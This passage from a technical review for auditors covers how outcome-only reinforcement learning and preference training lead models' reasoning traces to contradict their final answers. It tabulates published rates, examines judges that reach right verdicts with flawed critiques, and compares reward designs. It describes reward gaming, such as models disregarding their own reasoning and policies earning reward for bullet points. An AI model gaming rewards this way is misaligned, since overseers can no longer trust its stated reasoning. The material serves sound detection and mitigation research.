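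Nearly all of the increase in inconsistency came late in training. Overall inconsistency was 5% before training, 6% at step 60 and 19% by step 140, so an auditor who sampled the run only at step 60 would have found little wrong. The share of responses that were both correct and consistent peaked at about 51% between steps 20 and 30 and then declined.

The ViRL run in the comparison with GSM8K ended with 8.2% of responses inconsistent, and its accuracy figures imply that 3.0% were correct but inconsistent. The paper doesn't explain why this run ended at 8% and the other at 19%, so one run's rate is a poor predictor of another's, even with the same starting model and dataset.

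After the GSM8K run, inconsistency on the same image benchmarks fell from 5.0% to 3.4% and the correct-but-inconsistent rate fell from 1.9% to 1.2%, while accuracy rose by almost three points. Rewarding only the answer therefore doesn't always increase contradictions.

### Exams in law and medicine

Text-only models can develop the same problem. When Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions from a judicial exam, the share of inconsistent responses rose from 7% to 31%. The share of responses that were correct but inconsistent rose from 0.8% to 13.5%. Most of the increase came from over-selection and dissociated answers, while over-exclusion became only slightly more common.

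The team also tested the model on law questions made by recombining the options, so that recognising one correct option would no longer reveal the rest. Inconsistency on these questions rose from 8.0% to 44.6%. The share of responses that were both correct and consistent was 14.5% before training and 14.6% after. On the original questions, that share had risen from 28.5% to 45.0%. Much of what the model learned seems to have depended on how the exam grouped its options.

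The results in medicine were less clear. Overall inconsistency rose from 11.3% to 18.7%, but the correct-but-inconsistent rate fell slightly, from 6.9% to 5.8%. All of the increase came from responses with wrong answers, which earn no reward. A rise in overall inconsistency therefore does not by itself show that training is rewarding more contradictions.

### Video, puzzles and audio

Huang and colleagues found that inconsistency rose less, by 3.9 points on MathVista and 2.6 points on MMVU, after training on 9,200 image and video questions. Their starting model had already learned from worked examples. Accuracy on MMVU also fell slightly, from 61.3% to 60.8%.

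*VIDEOP2R* reports much larger increases for two other video models, Video-R1 and VideoRFT. In both, the share of reasoning traces that were inconsistent with the final answer rose from under 5% after supervised training on worked examples to at least 16% after reinforcement learning with a single reward for the whole response.

*CORA* covers the widest range of tasks. Its benchmark results show how inconsistent the models were after standard GRPO, but they include no measurements from before reinforcement learning, so they can't show how much of the inconsistency GRPO caused.

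| Model | CVBench (spatial) | MathVision | MathVista | PuzzleVQA | AlgoPuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 17.8% | 47.0% | 74.9% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.6% | 10.8% | 16.1% | 30.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.4% | 25.5% | 10.1% | 32.7% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1% | 15.8% | 9.9% | 16.3% | 12.5% |

The highest rates probably reflect traces with no conclusion. The 15.8% figure for MathVision is doubtful because it conflicts with the paper's later breakdown. The two sets of figures nearly agree on PuzzleVQA, where 12.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses were correct but inconsistent, or about one in six of its correct answers.

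*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an audio model, trained with outcome rewards, that had to count how many times a telephone rang. Its trace correctly counted three rings, but it answered 2. This example doesn't show how often audio models contradict themselves.

### The published rates side by side

In the table below, an arrow separates the rates before and after reinforcement learning. A rate without an arrow has no earlier measurement.

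| Study and model | Task | Answer format | Judge | Responses counted | Inconsistent | Correct but inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, main ViRL run | Five image benchmarks | 80% multiple choice | Unnamed model | 2,500 | 5.0% → 19.2% | 1.7% → 6.2% |
| Same model, other ViRL run | Same | Same | Same | 2,500 | 5.0% → 8.2% | 1.9% → 3.0% |
| Same model, GSM8K run | Same | Same | Same | 2,500 | 5.0% → 3.4% | 1.9% → 1.2% |
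| Lin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Law exam, text | Multiple choice, sometimes several correct | DeepSeek-V3 | 2,114 | 7.7% → 30.7% | 0.8% → 13.5% |
| Same starting model | Medical exam, text | Multiple choice | DeepSeek-V3 | 1,272 | 11.3% → 18.7% | 6.9% → 5.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B after supervised training | MathVista, images | Multiple choice | GPT-4o-mini | All test responses | 14.8% → 18.7% | Not given |
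| Same model | MMVU, video | Multiple choice | GPT-4o-mini | All test responses | 17.7% → 20.3% | Not given |
| *VIDEOP2R*, Video-R1 and VideoRFT | Video benchmarks | Multiple choice | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Average over benchmarks | Under 5% → at least 16% | Not given |
| *CORA*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | PuzzleVQA, images | Multiple choice | GPT-5 | Responses with a readable trace and answer | 16.3% | 12.9% |
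| Ovalle and colleagues, six models | General knowledge, English text | Multiple choice | Llama 4 Scout | Responses with a valid option letter | 0.9–3.1% | 0.5–1.8% |
| Same models | Same, Korean text | Multiple choice | Llama 4 Scout | Same | 8.5–13.3% | 5.1–7.2% |

Changes within a study are more informative than differences between studies. Huang and colleagues started from the supervised model released with Video-R1 and measured 17.7% on MMVU, while *VIDEOP2R* apparently puts the same model below 5%. The two studies used different judges and benchmarks, which seems to have affected the results more than reinforcement learning did in some of these experiments.

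The table leaves out the rate of about 25% that Wang and colleagues report for two vision tasks, because their measure can count responses that contain no contradiction.

### Larger models and other languages

All the before-and-after measurements in the table come from models with about 7 billion parameters. Ovalle and colleagues tested text models with 32 billion parameters or more, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but did not compare them with earlier versions. Their English rates were low, at 0.9% to 3.1%, but without that comparison we can't tell whether reinforcement learning made these models more or less consistent. Anyone training a large text model would have to measure that directly.

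Qwen3-32B is the most relevant of the six models because the team tested it both with and without extended thinking. Thinking lowered the inconsistency rate in every language except Ukrainian, including from 2.2% to 0.9% in English. Longer traces therefore don't necessarily contain more contradictions.

The high rates in Korean may be partly an artefact. For correct answers, the inconsistency rate was between 6.3% and 8.9% in Korean for all six models, but never above 2.7% in any other language. A jump that large in a single language could come from the translator or the judge as easily as from the models. The team translated all non-English responses into English before judging them, and a Spanish speaker found errors in two of 30 translations from Spanish. An error rate that high could account for all of the inconsistency measured in Spanish, which was at most 4.2%. The judge agreed with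 human readers about a trace's conclusion in only 62.5% of 24 test cases.

### Whether the trace or the answer is right

The studies differ on whether the reasoning or the final answer is more often right when the two conflict. Huang and colleagues found correct reasoning with a wrong answer far more often than wrong reasoning with a correct answer in Video-R1's responses to MMVU (18.4% against 2.5%). *CORA* reports that the final answer was right more often than the trace's conclusion.

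Counts of right and wrong answers settle part of this disagreement. If an inconsistent response has the right answer, its trace must have reached a wrong conclusion or none. If the answer is wrong, the trace may have reached the right conclusion, a wrong one or none. The table gives these counts as percentages of all responses after standard outcome-based training.

| Data | Inconsistent, right answer | Inconsistent, wrong answer | Inconsistent responses that were right | Consistent responses that were right |
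|---|---|---|---|---|
| PuzzleVQA | 12.9% | 3.6% | 78% | 75% |
| Law exam | 13.5% | 17.3% | 44% | 65% |
| Image benchmarks, multiple choice | 7.0% | 13.4% | 34% | 61% |
| Medical exam | 5.8% | 12.9% | 31% | 71% |
| Image benchmarks, open-ended | 3.1% | 11.6% | 21% | 49% |
| MathVision | 1.5% | 59.2% | 2% | 23% |

On PuzzleVQA, the trace can have been right in at most 22% of the inconsistent responses, so the answer was clearly right more often. In the other rows, most inconsistent responses had wrong answers, and the trace could have been right more often than the answer. *CORA* counts missing conclusions as inconsistent, which also favours the answer in its comparison because a missing conclusion can never be right.

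The 18.4% from Huang and colleagues is hard to take at face value. Video-R1 answered 62.9% of the MMVU questions correctly. If its traces had reached the right conclusion as often as the two percentages suggest, copying each trace's conclusion would have raised accuracy to about 79%. The team's own model, trained with a reward for consistency, reached 65.6%. Some of the reasoning classed as correct was probably sound but incomplete, and did not lead to the right option.

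These counts also help to distinguish guesses from answers that the model worked out outside the trace. On PuzzleVQA, inconsistent responses were right about as often as consistent ones, so the trace seems to have contributed little to the answer. On the law exam, a correct response must name every correct option and no others. A blind guess among four options would be right about one time in 15, but 44% of the inconsistent responses were right. The rates for the medical exam and the multiple-choice image questions are closer to what guessing would produce. Judges' false alarms raise most of these percentages somewhat, because a consistent response flagged by mistake is more likely to be right than a truly inconsistent one.

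### Why contradictions spread even though they often fail

In every row except PuzzleVQA, inconsistent responses were right less often than consistent ones. Inconsistency still became more common in the law and image runs, although the theorem by Wen and colleagues might suggest that GRPO should make it rarer given that difference.

Question difficulty could explain this, because GRPO compares a response only with others to the same question. Suppose that on easy questions nearly every response is consistent and right, while on hard questions consistent responses succeed 20% of the time and inconsistent ones 30%. GRPO would reinforce the inconsistent responses to the hard questions because they do better than average there. Across all questions, inconsistent responses would still look much less successful, because most of them come from hard questions.

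The law results fit this explanation. After training, 42% of the responses with wrong answers were inconsistent, compared with 23% of those with right answers. But the same pattern could arise if the model produces more inconsistent responses on hard questions, whatever the reward. An auditor with access to the training logs can check whether the reward directly reinforces inconsistent rollouts by averaging their advantages. A positive average means that it does.

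### What moves the rate

Lucky guesses are more likely when there are few possible answers, and Jia and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this. In their main run, the correct-but-inconsistent rate rose from 2.4% to 7.0% on multiple-choice questions and from 0.2% to 3.1% on open-ended ones. On the multiple-choice questions, the model often reached one answer in its trace, then boxed the letter of another option or guessed the nearest one.

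The increase on open-ended questions is harder to explain by luck. If an unsound trace had a 1% chance of reaching the right answer, the correct-but-inconsistent rate could never exceed 1%. Either the model had a better way of finding those answers than guessing, or the chance of guessing them was higher than 1%, as it is for small whole numbers. The model may also have learned to disregard its trace on multiple-choice questions and then done the same on open-ended ones.

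Lin and colleagues tested the effect of answer format more directly by training on the same exam questions as if they were open-ended and rewarding only exact matches. Consistency stayed close to its starting level, at 90.6% in law and 89.1% in medicine. However, the training didn't work, and the share of responses that were both correct and consistent fell from 28.5% to 25.6% in law and from 42.5% to 36.0% in medicine. When a model rarely earns a reward, training has few chances to reinforce contradictions, so this experiment is only weak evidence that the open-ended format protects against them.

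The correct-but-inconsistent rate can rise without images, since its largest increase came from the text-only law exam. The contrast between GSM8K and ViRL doesn't establish that images make the problem worse, because the two datasets also differ in other ways, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. GSM8K is easy, so a 7-billion-parameter model probably answers many of its questions correctly in all eight rollouts, and GRPO makes no update on those questions. Images can also inflate the measured rate when a text-only judge can't see what the options show.

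Larger models tend to be more consistent. Before any reinforcement learning, 25.7% of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's responses on the law exam were inconsistent, compared with 7.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version. In *CORA*, the larger Qwen2.5-VL model had a lower rate than the smaller one on all five benchmarks. But Jia and colleagues found that the correct-but-inconsistent rate rose during training in both the 3-billion and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL.

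Larger models can also reason better without their reasoning agreeing more closely with their answers. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares text models trained with GRPO. As model size increased from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the score a language model gave for overall reasoning quality rose from 0.12 to 0.75. An entailment score, which measures whether the reasoning supports the conclusion, rose only from 0.476 to 0.491. Neither score is a contradiction rate, but the entailment score is closer to one.

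Longer training increased inconsistency in the main ViRL run and on the law exam, and *CORA* reports that inconsistency often increased during training. In the GSM8K run, it stayed within a narrow range. The number of training steps is therefore not enough to predict the rate of inconsistency, so an auditor should sample rollouts at regular intervals, including from the final checkpoint. An auditor who can check only one checkpoint should choose the one the developer plans to release.

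## How often preference pairs and trained judges carry them

A preference dataset doesn't change during training, so an auditor needs to count its self-contradicting traces only once. Those in the chosen responses matter most, because training makes the whole chosen response more likely.

### How current recipes pick the chosen response

Pang and colleagues built their pairs in 2024 by preferring a right answer to a wrong one, and later recipes do the same. In *MDPO*, Lin sampled several solutions to each problem in the GSM8K and MATH training sets and kept the problems that had both right and wrong answers. The recipe also includes pairs of partial solutions, most of which depend on final answers too. To find a bad step, Lin looked for the point after which more continuations end in a wrong answer, then preferred a continuation that ends in the right one. Lin had GPT-4 read the steps themselves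 only to find calculation errors.

In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) reused the preference pairs from Light-R1, an open recipe for training reasoning models. They started with 3,000 pairs and kept 1,659 after removing repeated questions and pairs whose two final answers matched. They then had a 1.5-billion-parameter model attempt 5,000 other problems and used its wrong answers as the rejected responses in 2,475 new pairs. None of these filters checks whether the reasoning in a chosen response agrees with its final answer.

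Removing pairs with identical answers makes sense if the label only reflects answers. But it also removes any pair in which both responses answer 10 and the reasoning in only one of them derives −11, and those pairs could teach a model to prefer the consistent trace. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead kept only traces with right answers and ranked them by the quality of the reasoning.

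Wu and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 read both solutions in every pair and score the reasoning in the rejected one from 1 to 5. Only about 3.5% scored 4 or 5, so good reasoning was seldom penalised. They didn't have the model score the chosen solution, though with one more question per pair it could also have counted the contradictions in the chosen solutions.

### An estimate from exam questions

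Neither paper reports how many chosen traces contradict their answers, but Lin and colleagues' law exam counts in *CLARITY* allow a rough estimate. After standard reinforcement learning, 23.1% of correct responses and 41.6% of wrong ones were inconsistent. If a developer drew one correct and one wrong response at random for each pair, the pairs would divide as follows.

| | Rejected trace consistent | Rejected trace inconsistent |
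|---|---|---|
| Chosen trace consistent | 45.0% | 32.0% |
| Chosen trace inconsistent | 13.5% | 9.6% |

In 32.0% of pairs, the chosen response has a consistent trace and the rejected one has an inconsistent trace. The reverse is true in 13.5%. (The correct-but-inconsistent rate for these responses is also 13.5%, by coincidence.) The labels therefore favour consistency overall, but the inconsistent response was chosen in 30% of the pairs where only one trace is consistent. In 23.1% of all pairs, the chosen response has a trace that doesn't support its answer.

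More generally, let $c$ be the inconsistent share of correct responses and $w$ the inconsistent share of wrong ones. The label prefers the inconsistent trace in $c(1-w)$ of pairs and the consistent one in $(1-c)w$. The difference is

$$(1-c)\,w - c\,(1-w) = w - c$$

The label therefore favours consistency only if wrong responses are inconsistent more often than correct ones. The table applies the formula to other published counts. The last two rows use the PuzzleVQA results in *CORA* and the results for open-ended image questions in Jia and colleagues' main run. These rows are less precise because their inputs are rounded.

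| Source of the responses | Correct ones inconsistent, $c$ | Wrong ones inconsistent, $w$ | Pairs preferring the inconsistent trace | Pairs preferring the consistent trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law exam, Qwen2.5-7B before reinforcement learning | 2.7% | 9.8% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| Law exam, after | 23.1% | 41.6% | 13.5% | 32.0% |
| Law exam, GPT-4o | 1.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Medical exam, Qwen2.5-7B before reinforcement learning | 14.0% | 8.7% | 12.8% | 7.5% |
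| Medical exam, after | 9.1% | 35.4% | 5.9% | 32.2% |
| PuzzleVQA, after | 17% | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Open-ended image questions, after | 7% | 21% | 5% | 20% |

In two of the seven rows, the label would prefer inconsistent traces more often than consistent ones. The gap for PuzzleVQA is small, but the one for the medical exam is too large to be chance. That row describes a model before reinforcement learning, which is when many developers build preference pairs. (The published figures for GPT-4o on the medical exam conflict with each other, so the table omits them.)

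The estimate assumes that the judge's verdicts are right and that new datasets resemble these questions, which are mostly multiple choice. Most of the recipes above use mathematics problems with open answers, where the rate is probably much lower. Jia and colleagues found that at most 0.2% of GSM8K rollouts were both rewarded and inconsistent, which suggests that the preferred trace would be inconsistent in well under 1% of pairs built from such problems.

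### Pairs from the same question

Real pairs also break the assumption of independent draws, because both responses answer the same question. On a confusing question, both traces are more likely to be inconsistent, so fewer pairs contain one inconsistent trace and one consistent one than independent draws would produce.

Suppose that half the pairs come from easy questions, where 10% of correct and 20% of wrong responses are inconsistent, and half from hard questions, where the shares are 36% and 63%. The averages are almost the same as on the law exam, but the share of pairs in which only the preferred trace is inconsistent falls from 13.5% to 10.7%. With the law exam's averages, that share could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 23.1%.

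The choice of questions can instead raise the share of chosen traces that are inconsistent. Questions that the model always answers correctly drop out because they provide no rejected response. If only the hard questions in the example provided pairs, 36% of the chosen traces would be inconsistent, but the share of pairs that rank an inconsistent trace above a consistent one would be 13.3%, about the same as before. An auditor should therefore report both numbers.

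Some recipes also build a fixed number of pairs per question. Pang and colleagues made ten pairs from 30 samples, so if only one sample had the right answer, it could be the chosen response in all ten. If its reasoning was faulty, the dataset would repeat the faulty trace ten times. GRPO similarly gives a lone correct response the largest advantage. Checking each distinct chosen response once and then counting the pairs it appears in would show how often faulty traces are repeated.

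### What training on such pairs does to the traces

In *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on its own solutions to ReClor, a set of logic questions from graduate admission tests, then trained it with DPO on pairs labelled by final answer. GPT-4o rated the resulting reasoning on 100 questions. Its scores for logical correctness rose from 3.28 to 3.41, but those for robustness, which covers whether the steps generalise and avoid contradictions, fell from 2.92 to 2.81. With only 100 questions, differences this small could be noise.

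The same team tested whether each generated rationale led the model to the right verdict on every answer option, not just to the right final choice. For one dataset of common-sense questions, 42% of the rationales passed, and for one of school science questions, 74% did. A rationale can fail because it never discusses some of the options, so many of the failures are probably not contradictions.

### Flawed critiques behind correct verdicts

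For a generative reward model, the trace is the written critique and the final answer is the verdict. Wang and colleagues measured how often such judges reach the right verdict with a flawed critique. They used the validation set of HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared two responses and explained their preferences. A program checked whether the judge chose the response that people preferred, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the judge's critique with people's explanations.

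| Judge | Correct preferences with a flawed critique |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.6% |
| RM-R1, a distilled 7-billion-parameter judge | 44.2% |

The team found much lower rates on MATH-500 using a similar check, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each solution with a reference solution. When judges chose the wrong response on HelpSteer3, their critiques were almost always flawed too.

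The team checked its measure on 49 critiques it had labelled by hand. Comparing each critique's core argument with that of the human critique gave the right result for 45 of them (about 92%). If errors were equally common in both directions, the corrected rates would be about 21%, 30% and 43%. Without the human critique, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged only about 73% of the critiques correctly, and GPT-4o-mini about 27%.

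These figures are not contradiction rates, because a critique can be flawed and still agree with the verdict, as in the French Revolution example. A critique can also differ from the human one because there were two good reasons to prefer the same response.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested more judges in *R-Align*. They define "spurious correctness" as the share of correct verdicts whose critique misses the reasons in a reference critique. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference critiques and checked whether each judge's critique matched. It wrote the references from human reviews for HelpSteer3, but from only the correct label for the other two datasets.

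| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.4% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 12.5% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 24.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-8B after outcome-only training | 44.6% | 25.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-14B after outcome-only training | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
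| RRM-32B | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3 is less than half of what Wang and colleagues found for the same model and dataset, so the result depends heavily on the reference critiques and the grading. The references may also favour Gemini models, and the very low rates for Gemini 3 Pro mostly measure its agreement with itself. Stronger models generally did better, and the newest judges in the table date from 2025, so current ones probably have lower rates.

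The Qwen3 rows come closest to a before-and-after measurement for judges. Rewarding only the verdict raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of all judgements with both a right verdict and a matching critique fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. The 8-billion-parameter model changed little, so outcome-only training doesn't always make critiques worse.

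### Critiques that argue for the other response

In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to compare two responses to a question, often about an image. They report that the judge frequently argued that response 2 was better and then output 1, though their main text doesn't give a rate. They blame the outcome reward and warn that the model may come to treat its reasoning as irrelevant. To address this, they added a reward for consistency.

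These contradictions were frequent, which is a little surprising because training should make them rarer. With two options, a judge that contradicts its critique gives the right verdict only when the critique favours the wrong response. If its critiques favour the right response 70% of the time and it contradicts them at random, only 30% of the contradictions earn a reward, compared with 70% of the consistent verdicts.

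Verdicts that contradict the judge's own critique could still persist if they tended to occur when the critique was wrong. They would also barely lower the judge's accuracy on very close comparisons, where the critique is right only about half the time. Zhang and colleagues chose such comparisons for reinforcement learning, using pairs on which GPT-4o needed at least two attempts to match the human verdict or failed three times.

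A judge's rationale and verdict can also contradict each other when only the rationale is rewarded, because a reward for one part does not constrain the other. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a judge trained this way gave verdicts inconsistent with its own reasoning.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, developed a score for how well a critique supports its verdict. The method gives each criterion $k$, such as correctness or clarity, a weight $\omega_k$, with the weights adding up to 1. It then converts the critique into a range $[L_k, U_k]$ for each criterion, where 1 means that response A is better and −1 that B is. A criterion that the critique never mentions gets the full range from −1 to 1. For a verdict $v$, which is 1 for A and −1 for B, the support is the worst case over all values $d_k$ in those ranges:

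$$B(v) = \min_{L_k \le d_k \le U_k} \; v \sum_k \omega_k d_k$$

If $B(v)$ is positive, the verdict follows from the critique no matter what the judge might have said about the missing criteria. The table applies this to two invented critiques, using the paper's weights for general questions.

| Criterion | Weight | First critique | Second critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.30 | B is better | A is better |
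| Following instructions | 0.30 | B is better | Not mentioned |
| Completeness | 0.25 | B is better | B is better |
| Clarity | 0.15 | A is better | Not mentioned |
| Support for choosing A | | −0.70 | −0.40 |
| Support for choosing B | | +0.70 | −0.50 |

If the judge chooses A both times, the first response is a contradiction, because its critique supports B. The second is unsupported, because its critique favors neither answer. An auditor can separate the two faults by calculating how much each critique supports each verdict. The auditor needs to choose the weights carefully, since a critique might reasonably explain that clarity matters most for a particular question.

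Sun and colleagues count only the claims that pass a validity check. An auditor looking for contradictions should count every claim in the critique, because a judge that makes a false argument for B and then chooses A has still contradicted itself.

The paper's training method reduced the rate of non sequiturs from 21.5% to 3.3%. A non sequitur is closer to a contradiction than most flaws in a critique, but the paper counts flaws in individual reasons, so 21.5% is not the share of verdicts that contradict their critiques. An auditor could measure that share by treating each critique as a trace and using the same procedure as for other traces.

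### When a judge labels new data

A judge's contradictory critiques enter a new dataset only if the developer keeps them. If the developer keeps only the verdicts, a right verdict still gives a right label, but the critique is a poor way to check it. By Lai and colleagues' figures for the 14-billion-parameter judge after outcome-only training, about 40 of 100 verdicts on HelpSteer3 would be right with a matching critique, 35 right without one and 25 wrong.

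If the developer trains another judge on the critiques, the new judge learns to repeat their faults. Zhang and colleagues first trained their judge on comparisons written by GPT-4o, which had up to three attempts to match the human verdict. A judge that guessed at random, independently each time, would match it within three attempts 87.5% of the time. GPT-4o probably guessed much less often, and its attempts may have been nearly identical because the team set the temperature to 0. Even so, a matching verdict after several attempts is weak evidence that the comparison is sound.

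A developer can also use the verdicts directly as rewards for another model, which then learns to produce whatever the verdicts actually depend on. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The judge correctly chooses the more sympathetic reply, but it does so because the reply has bullet points. A model trained with this judge could earn rewards by adding bullet points to unsympathetic replies.

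The team used each of two judges with similar accuracy, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model. Rewards rose in both runs, but the model trained with RRM-32B, whose critiques were worse, collapsed on tests of reasoning, coding and instruction following, while the other improved. Across about seven judges, accuracy correlated only weakly with the trained model's average score (0.22 to 0.38), but the share of judgements with both a right verdict and a matching critique correlated strongly with it (0.92 to 0.96).

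Seven judges are too few to show that the critiques caused the difference, especially since the judges also differ in size and training. In one contrary result, the 14-billion-parameter judge wrote worse critiques after outcome-only training, but the model trained with it scored slightly higher than the model trained with the original judge (59.4 against 59.1).

These experiments also don't show whether judges detect contradictions in the responses they compare. A developer who plans to label reasoning data with a judge could test this by taking pairs of responses that both give the right answer and changing the conclusion of one reasoning trace to a wrong value, leaving its final answer unchanged. A judge that picks the unaltered response only about half the time would put contradictory responses on the chosen side as often as an answer key does.

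## Filtering the data and rewarding consistency

A developer who finds contradictions in a stored dataset can delete the flagged responses, rank them below better ones, or rebuild the preference pairs. In reinforcement learning, the developer can rewrite the questions or change the reward. Changing the reward needs the most care because, unlike stored data, a model in training can adapt to the checker.

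### Deleting flagged responses

Deleting flagged responses is the simplest choice and often loses little good data. In the earlier worked example, deleting all 720 flagged responses would remove 540 inconsistent ones along with 180 sound ones, or 3% of the correct responses.

Deleting inconsistent responses removes a larger share of hard questions from the data, because they have fewer correct responses. If 36% of correct responses are inconsistent, deletion removes 36% of the questions that have one correct response, but only about 5% of those that have three. A developer can therefore keep many hard questions by sampling more responses to them before filtering.

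Lee and colleagues tried a related filter, keeping only the rationales that gave the right verdict on every answer option. On the common-sense and school science questions, training on these rationales gave higher accuracy than training on every rationale that reached the right answer, even though fewer than half of the common-sense rationales passed. Looser filters did better still, and the best setting allowed two wrong verdicts per rationale on the common-sense and science questions and three out of four on the logic questions.

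Across three datasets and two base models, the filter raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.7 points over filtering by the final answer alone. A filter that checked only for contradictions would remove fewer rationales and might improve accuracy less.

### Rebuilding preference pairs

A developer can also keep a self-contradicting response as the rejected half of a preference pair and choose a response that is correct and consistent. Because the final answers match, the model has to learn from the difference in reasoning.

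These pairs can only come from questions that have both consistent and inconsistent correct responses. If a share $c$ of correct responses is inconsistent and a question has $k$ correct responses, the chance of having both kinds is $1 - c^k - (1-c)^k$, treating the responses as independent. With four correct responses, the chance is 65% at the law exam's rate of 23.1%, but only 11% at a rate of 3%. The checker also has to be more precise than for deletion, because wrongly flagging a sound response now trains the model to avoid sound reasoning instead of just wasting that response.

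Lee and colleagues mixed ordinary preference pairs, where a right answer is preferred to a wrong one, with new pairs where the preferred rationale contains more correct verdicts on the answer options. On the logic questions, the best mix was 60% new pairs. GPT-4o rated the resulting rationales slightly above those from ordinary pairs alone (2.95 against 2.81 for robustness, 3.51 against 3.41 for correctness), though on only 100 questions. Llama 3 8B reached 69.5% accuracy with this method but 77.4% when the team fine-tuned it on answers without rationales, so accuracy can't be the argument for better rationales on these questions.

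Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoME*, rebuilt pairs for an agent that operates a phone. Before each action, the agent summarises the screen, plans a subtask and decides what to do. The team measured how much each stage $T_e$ of this trace helped a reward model predict the correct action $a^*$, given the instruction, screen and history $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}(T_e) = \log \frac{p(a^* \mid x, T_1, \dots, T_e)}{p(a^* \mid x, T_1, \dots, T_{e-1})}$$

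A stage that points to the wrong action should get a negative score. For the chosen responses, the team looked for ones that reached the correct action and had a positive score at every stage. A rejected response could reach the wrong action, or reach the correct one with weaker reasoning.

The agent trained on these pairs chose the correct action 67.0% and 72.6% of the time on two datasets, compared with 65.4% and 70.2% when the pairs were built from outcomes alone. Without the pairs in which both responses were right, accuracy on the first dataset was 65.9%, so those pairs seem to account for much of the gain. However, Liu and colleagues don't count contradictions, and their method needs ten sampled responses per action and a trained reward model for each stage.

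### Making questions harder to guess

Lin and colleagues changed the format of their exam questions so that guessing would succeed less often. They turned each option into a separate statement and had DeepSeek-V3 polish the wording. Partway through training, they took the half of the questions that were easiest for the untrained model and combined statements from different questions into new ones, such as "Which of the following statements are correct?" Any combination could be correct, including none, and only the exact combination earned a reward. With four statements, a random guess succeeds one time in 16, compared with one in four when exactly one option is correct.

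The table compares this change with their one-point consistency penalty.

| Training | Law: correct | Law: correct and consistent | Medicine: correct | Medicine: correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 58.5% | 45.0% | 63.6% | 57.8% |
| New question format | 56.9% | 47.4% | 65.3% | 62.4% |
| Consistency penalty | 56.3% | 52.3% | 62.3% | 59.7% |
| Both | 56.4% | 54.4% | 66.2% | 63.3% |

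Most of the improvement came from the new format in medicine and from the consistency penalty in law. Guessing could explain the difference, because the law questions could already have several correct options, so the new format changed the odds of a correct guess much less. But the new questions were also harder and more varied, which may have helped in other ways.

Rewriting more questions wasn't better. When the team rewrote all of them, accuracy in law was 51.9%, compared with 56.4% when it rewrote half.

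### Why a simple bonus can favour wrong answers

The obvious way to reward consistency, adding a bonus $b$ to the reward of every consistent response, can reinforce wrong answers. Suppose a model produces eight rollouts for a hard question. One is right and consistent, one is right but contradicts itself, four are wrong but consistent, and two are wrong and inconsistent. If a right answer earns 1 and $b = 1$, the rewards for these four groups are 2, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of about 0.60 across the eight rollouts. Each consistent wrong answer then gets an advantage of +0.21, the same as the right answer that contradicts itself. If only the answer were rewarded, each wrong response would get −0.58.

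GRPO reinforces a consistent wrong answer whenever the consistency bonus is larger than the group's mean reward. A smaller bonus makes this less common, but it doesn't help when every answer in the group is wrong. If four of eight wrong answers are consistent, each of those four gets an advantage of +1 whether the bonus is 1 or 0.01, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

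The penalty Lin and colleagues used has the same effect as a bonus of 1, because GRPO uses only differences from the mean. This may partly explain why wrong but consistent responses became more common in their law experiment and plain accuracy fell by about two points.

### Better reward designs

**Multiplying the rewards.** Zhang and colleagues noticed the problem with a separate bonus when training their judge and used a product instead:

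$$R = \text{correct} \times (1 + 0.5 \times \text{consistent}) + 0.5 \times \text{format}$$

Each term is 1 if the response has the property and 0 if not. A wrong answer now earns nothing for consistency. But a self-contradicting response with the right answer still earns 1 point, compared with 1.5 for a consistent one, not counting format, so training can still reinforce it strongly.

**Normalising the rewards separately.** *CORA* computes one advantage for the task reward, which covers correctness and format, and another for the classifier's consistency score:

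$$A = \alpha\,\frac{r_{\text{task}} - \mu_{\text{task}}}{\sigma_{\text{task}}} + \beta\,\frac{r_{\text{cons}} - \mu_{\text{cons}}}{\sigma_{\text{cons}}}$$

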